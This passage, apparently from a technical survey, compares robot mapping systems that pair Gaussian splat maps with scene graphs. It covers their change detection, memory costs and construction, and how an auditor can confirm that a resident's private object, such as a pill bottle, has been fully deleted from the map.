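For each matched object $i$, $d_i$ is the distance it has moved, $c_i$ is the similarity of its old and new features, and $r_i$ is the reliability of the observation. The $w$ values are weights, and the last term is the share of edges that appear in only one of the two graphs. At the chosen threshold of 0.45, the software detected 95 percent of real changes and gave false alarms in 4 percent of unchanged cases.

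With this score, the software could miss the removal of a small object. Suppose the bedroom graph has eight edges, each with a weight of 1: five objects "inside" the room, two objects "on" the nightstand, and the nightstand "next to" the bed. If the resident takes the bottle away and nothing else changes, two of the eight edges disappear. $D$ is then 0.25, so the software doesn't update and the bottle stays in memory. MIF's 98 percent success with removed objects comes from trials in which the robot was looking for the object, so it doesn't show how often the robot would notice a missing bottle in passing.

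Another test by Jiang and colleagues gives better evidence that the splats help. A walking humanoid shakes its camera, so they used the splat map to render steadier pictures and built scene graphs from those. The share of objects found rose from 61 percent with the raw images to 92 percent with the renderings at a fast walk, and from 87 to 94 percent at a slow walk. A wheeled home robot would probably gain less because it shakes less.

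Density alone was not enough to find objects reliably, even in an office where nothing had changed. Feature-Splatting, a feature-distilled splat map, found 65 percent of the requested objects, compared with 74 percent for HOV-SG and 92 percent for MIF.

### Storage and computing time

Image-text features take up much of the memory in a searchable dense map. MIF trains a compact feature of 32 numbers for each Gaussian, and a small network converts it back for searching. According to the abstract, this distillation cuts semantic memory by 91.4 percent, but the abstract doesn't identify the system or feature size the figure refers to.

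In the detailed results, MIF uses less than 4 GB of graphics memory, compared with 18.45 GB for LangSplat, a saving of at least 78 percent. A version of MIF with features twice as long, at 64 numbers each, needed 18 GB. That is more than four times the memory, so something besides feature length must differ between the versions. With the shorter features, the robot found slightly fewer objects at a fast walk, 86 percent compared with 88 percent. The complete system still needs a desktop workstation, so camera images leave the robot.

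*ReLaGS* (Xie, Arafa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on combining splats with a scene graph, reports the resources each layer requires. It compares its method with RelationField, a radiance field that also stores features and relations. The row for the labelled map is an estimate, assuming 100 square metres of surface, one point every 2.5 cm and 16 bytes per point.

| Map or layer | Storage | Time to build | Graphics memory |
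|---|---|---|---|
| Scene graph in ReLaGS | 2.2 MB | 0.1 minutes | 3.0 GB |
| Labelled map | 2.6 MB | not estimated | not estimated |
| Image-text features in ReLaGS | 10.6 MB | 1.5 minutes | 7.5 GB |
| Splat map in ReLaGS | 52.2 MB | 11 minutes | 3.2 GB |
| RelationField | 500 MB | 60 minutes | 32 GB |

The graph takes up about a twenty-fourth as much space as the splats, but its six-second build time excludes the time needed to create the splats and their features. RelationField's size isn't typical of radiance fields, since the original NeRF fits in 5 MB without features. All these files are small enough for a home robot's disk. Graphics memory is a tighter limit, which gives an operator a reason to process the map on a remote server.

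### How a combined map works

OGScene3D builds a splat map and a scene graph together. ReLaGS starts from a finished splat map and adds the graph in five steps.

1. *Prune.* The software finds the largest weight, $T_i\alpha_i$, that each Gaussian has in any pixel of the training views. It deletes the Gaussian if this weight is below a small threshold.
2. *Group.* It merges neighbouring Gaussians into small patches, then into parts and objects, guided by outlines from a segmentation model. Each Gaussian belongs to exactly one group at each level, so a Gaussian on the bottle's cap might belong to the cap and to object 147.
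3. *Describe.* It computes a CLIP embedding for each group in every view that shows it, discards views that differ strongly from the rest, and averages the others.
4. *Link.* It connects objects that are close together, and a trained network predicts an embedding for each relation.
5. *Search.* Given "pill bottle, on, nightstand", it looks for groups that match the two objects, compares the edges between them with the embedding of "on", and returns the Gaussians of the best-matching bottle.

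Pruning helps an auditor because it removes many hidden Gaussians that no picture would reveal. It also improved search on the LERF-OVS test, raising the mean IoU from 56 to 62 percent, and discarding unusual views raised it to 64 percent. At its best setting, this second filter can't help with an object that appears in ten views or fewer. It drops a view only if its similarity score is more than three standard deviations below the average, which is impossible with so few views.

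When a search included a relation, ReLaGS reached an IoU of 56 percent on scanned rooms, compared with 53 percent for RelationField and 49 percent for LangSplat. But ReLaGS's graph is less readable than those in earlier sections because its edges contain embeddings instead of words, so an auditor has to compare each edge with a list of possible relations. In a test with 27 relations, the true one was among the three best matches 79 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues also had a vision-language model name the relations from numbered pictures, but this version scored only 10 percent.

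DGSG-Mind builds its map while the robot moves. It divides the room into 3 cm cubes, called voxels. Each voxel stores up to three possible object numbers and how often the software has assigned each one. A separate table links the voxels to their Gaussians. The graph's node for the bottle contains its position, box, category, caption, role and best view. Its edge to the nightstand comes from a simple rule about their positions.

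When someone asks for "the pill bottle next to the lamp", a vision-language model identifies the target and the reference object. The software selects up to five candidates for each, renders a view for each candidate bottle, and writes the object numbers on the image. The model then chooses a bottle using the images and the text of the graph.

DGSG-Mind also updates the Gaussians and the graph together. If an object's rendering no longer matches the camera image in depth, appearance and CLIP features, the software deletes the object's Gaussians and node. In the 50 trials described earlier, it handled 43 changes correctly (19 of 20 removals, 17 of 20 additions and 7 of 10 moves), compared with 34 for DynamicGSG with ACE. These trials measured whether the map was up to date, not whether a recognition program could still find traces of a removed object.

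### Faults between the graph and the splats

Object numbers let an operator look up the bottle's Gaussians instead of selecting them by vote. But the graph and the Gaussians can conflict, or both can contain the same error.

The first check is to compare the two lists. Suppose an operator has deleted the bottle and reports that the job is finished. The auditor counts the Gaussians for each object number and looks for the matching node (the counts are invented):

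| Object number | Gaussians | Node | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 7,500 | nightstand | The lists agree |
| 115 | 2,100 | lamp | The lists agree |
| 147 | 38 | none | Gaussians remain after deletion |
| 163 | 0 | glue stick | A node remains after deletion |
| none | 5,200 | none | Gaussians with no entry |

If both lists are database tables, this query finds Gaussians whose node has gone:

```
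SELECT object_id, COUNT(*)
FROM   gaussians
WHERE  object_id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM nodes)
GROUP  BY object_id;
```

The query returns the 38 leftover Gaussians from the bottle. It skips the 5,200 that have no number, so the auditor has to count those separately. Reversing the comparison finds the leftover "glue stick" node.

In ReLaGS, the auditor should repeat the comparison for parts as well as whole objects, because the group for the bottle's cap could remain after the group for the bottle is deleted. In DGSG-Mind, the auditor should search all three number slots in every voxel. Ge and colleagues describe deleting the Gaussians, the node and its edges, but don't mention clearing the voxel counts. If the counts for object 147 remain, they show where something stood and roughly how large it was. The stored best view may also be a photograph of the bottle.

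The auditor can examine Gaussians without a number by repeating the earlier check for unseen Gaussians, which means plotting them by position and rendering each compact group alone.

This check is especially important for OpenSplatGraph. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its graph isn't a complete inventory, because objects enter it only through searches. Even a search may not add the bottle, because the software uses 5 cm voxels and discards any group of fewer than 10. The bottle can touch at most 12, and the camera may not see all of them, so the bottle could remain in the dense map without ever getting a node.

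The same system matches a new search result to an existing node only if the two have the same label and their centres are within 35 cm. If the labels come from the search phrases, searching for "pill bottle" and then "medicine" could create two nodes for one bottle, which the earlier search by position would catch. The system could also treat two different pill bottles 30 cm apart as the same object.

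Wrong grouping is the hardest fault to find, because both lists contain the same mistake. DGSG-Mind can merge the bottle into the nightstand much as ConceptGraphs can. Suppose that all the bottle's voxels carry the nightstand's number. When the detector later outlines the bottle alone, the software compares it with the nightstand using

$$S = 0.4\,S_{\text{space}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{outline}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{CLIP}}$$

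The spatial score is 1, because every voxel already belongs to the nightstand. The outline score is the IoU of the two outlines, about 0.016 if the bottle covers 720 pixels and the nightstand 45,600. With a CLIP similarity of 0.6, the total is 0.53. This exceeds the merge threshold in both of the researchers' settings, 0.4 and 0.3, so the software merges the two and the bottle never gets its own number.

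The graph and the splats then both contain a nightstand, so the list comparison passes. To find the bottle, the auditor can render the nightstand's Gaussians alone and look for anything that doesn't belong. A second segmentation model can also regroup the Gaussians independently. The auditor should review every disagreement of more than, say, 100 Gaussians rather than use a percentage threshold, because the bottle's 400 Gaussians are only 5 percent of the merged object. If both models make the same mistake, an inventory that someone took in the real room may still reveal it.

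Object numbers can also change. When an object moves, DGSG-Mind deletes the old entry and creates one with a new number. If the resident has moved the bottle twice, three backups could store it under three different numbers. A deletion list that contains only obj_0147 would miss the bottle in two of those backups, so the list should also include every known position of the bottle and the dates when it was there.

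### Keeping labels instead of pictures

A builder can avoid some of these problems by storing less. *Gaussian Splatting Feature Fields for Privacy-Preserving Visual Localization* describes GSFFs, a counterpart to ppNeSF for splat maps. These maps keep enough information for a robot to work out its position, but no colours or detailed features.

The software first fits an ordinary splat map to photographs. It then trains features for the Gaussians and a network that computes matching features from camera images. It sorts the Gaussians into 34 groups, mainly by which ones are neighbours, and gives each Gaussian the label of the group whose average feature fits it best. It then deletes the colours and features. The labels are numbers without names. There are so few for a whole scene that the bottle would probably share one with the nightstand.

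To find its position, the robot uses the network to label each pixel of its camera image. It then renders the map's labels from a guessed position and adjusts the guess until the two label images match.

The researchers tested the same system with detailed features and with labels. The table shows the percentage of images placed within 5 cm and 5 degrees of the true camera pose, averaged across scenes.

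| Test | With features | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7Scenes, median error in six scenes | 0.4 to 1.3 cm | 0.8 to 2.0 cm |
| 7Scenes, median error on the staircase | 25.1 cm | 28.2 cm |
| 7Scenes, images placed correctly | 85% | 80% |
| Indoor6, images placed correctly, 34 labels | 57% | 37% |
| Indoor6, images placed correctly, 84 labels | 66% | 52% |

In most of the small 7Scenes locations, switching to labels added less than a centimetre to the median error. The added error was much larger on Indoor6, whose scenes, like a home, have several rooms and large changes in lighting. Using 84 labels recovered much of the lost accuracy. But more labels also divide the room more finely, so an operator can't assume that the privacy protection stays the same.

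The map also becomes about 80 percent smaller, because one label replaces the 48 of each Gaussian's 59 numbers that store colour.

As with ppNeSF, the bottle's position and rough shape remain in the map. The auditor also has to check the network for camera images, which learned from photographs of the same rooms and might contain traces of them. The robot gets its first guess by comparing the camera image with stored descriptions of earlier images, and those descriptions need their own deletion check.

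A robot can't use a map of this kind alone to carry out a request such as "bring me the pill bottle". An operator could pair the map with a small scene graph that lists only objects the resident has agreed to. Deleting the bottle's node would stop the robot from finding the bottle by name, but the operator would still have to remove the bottle-shaped group of Gaussians from the dense map.
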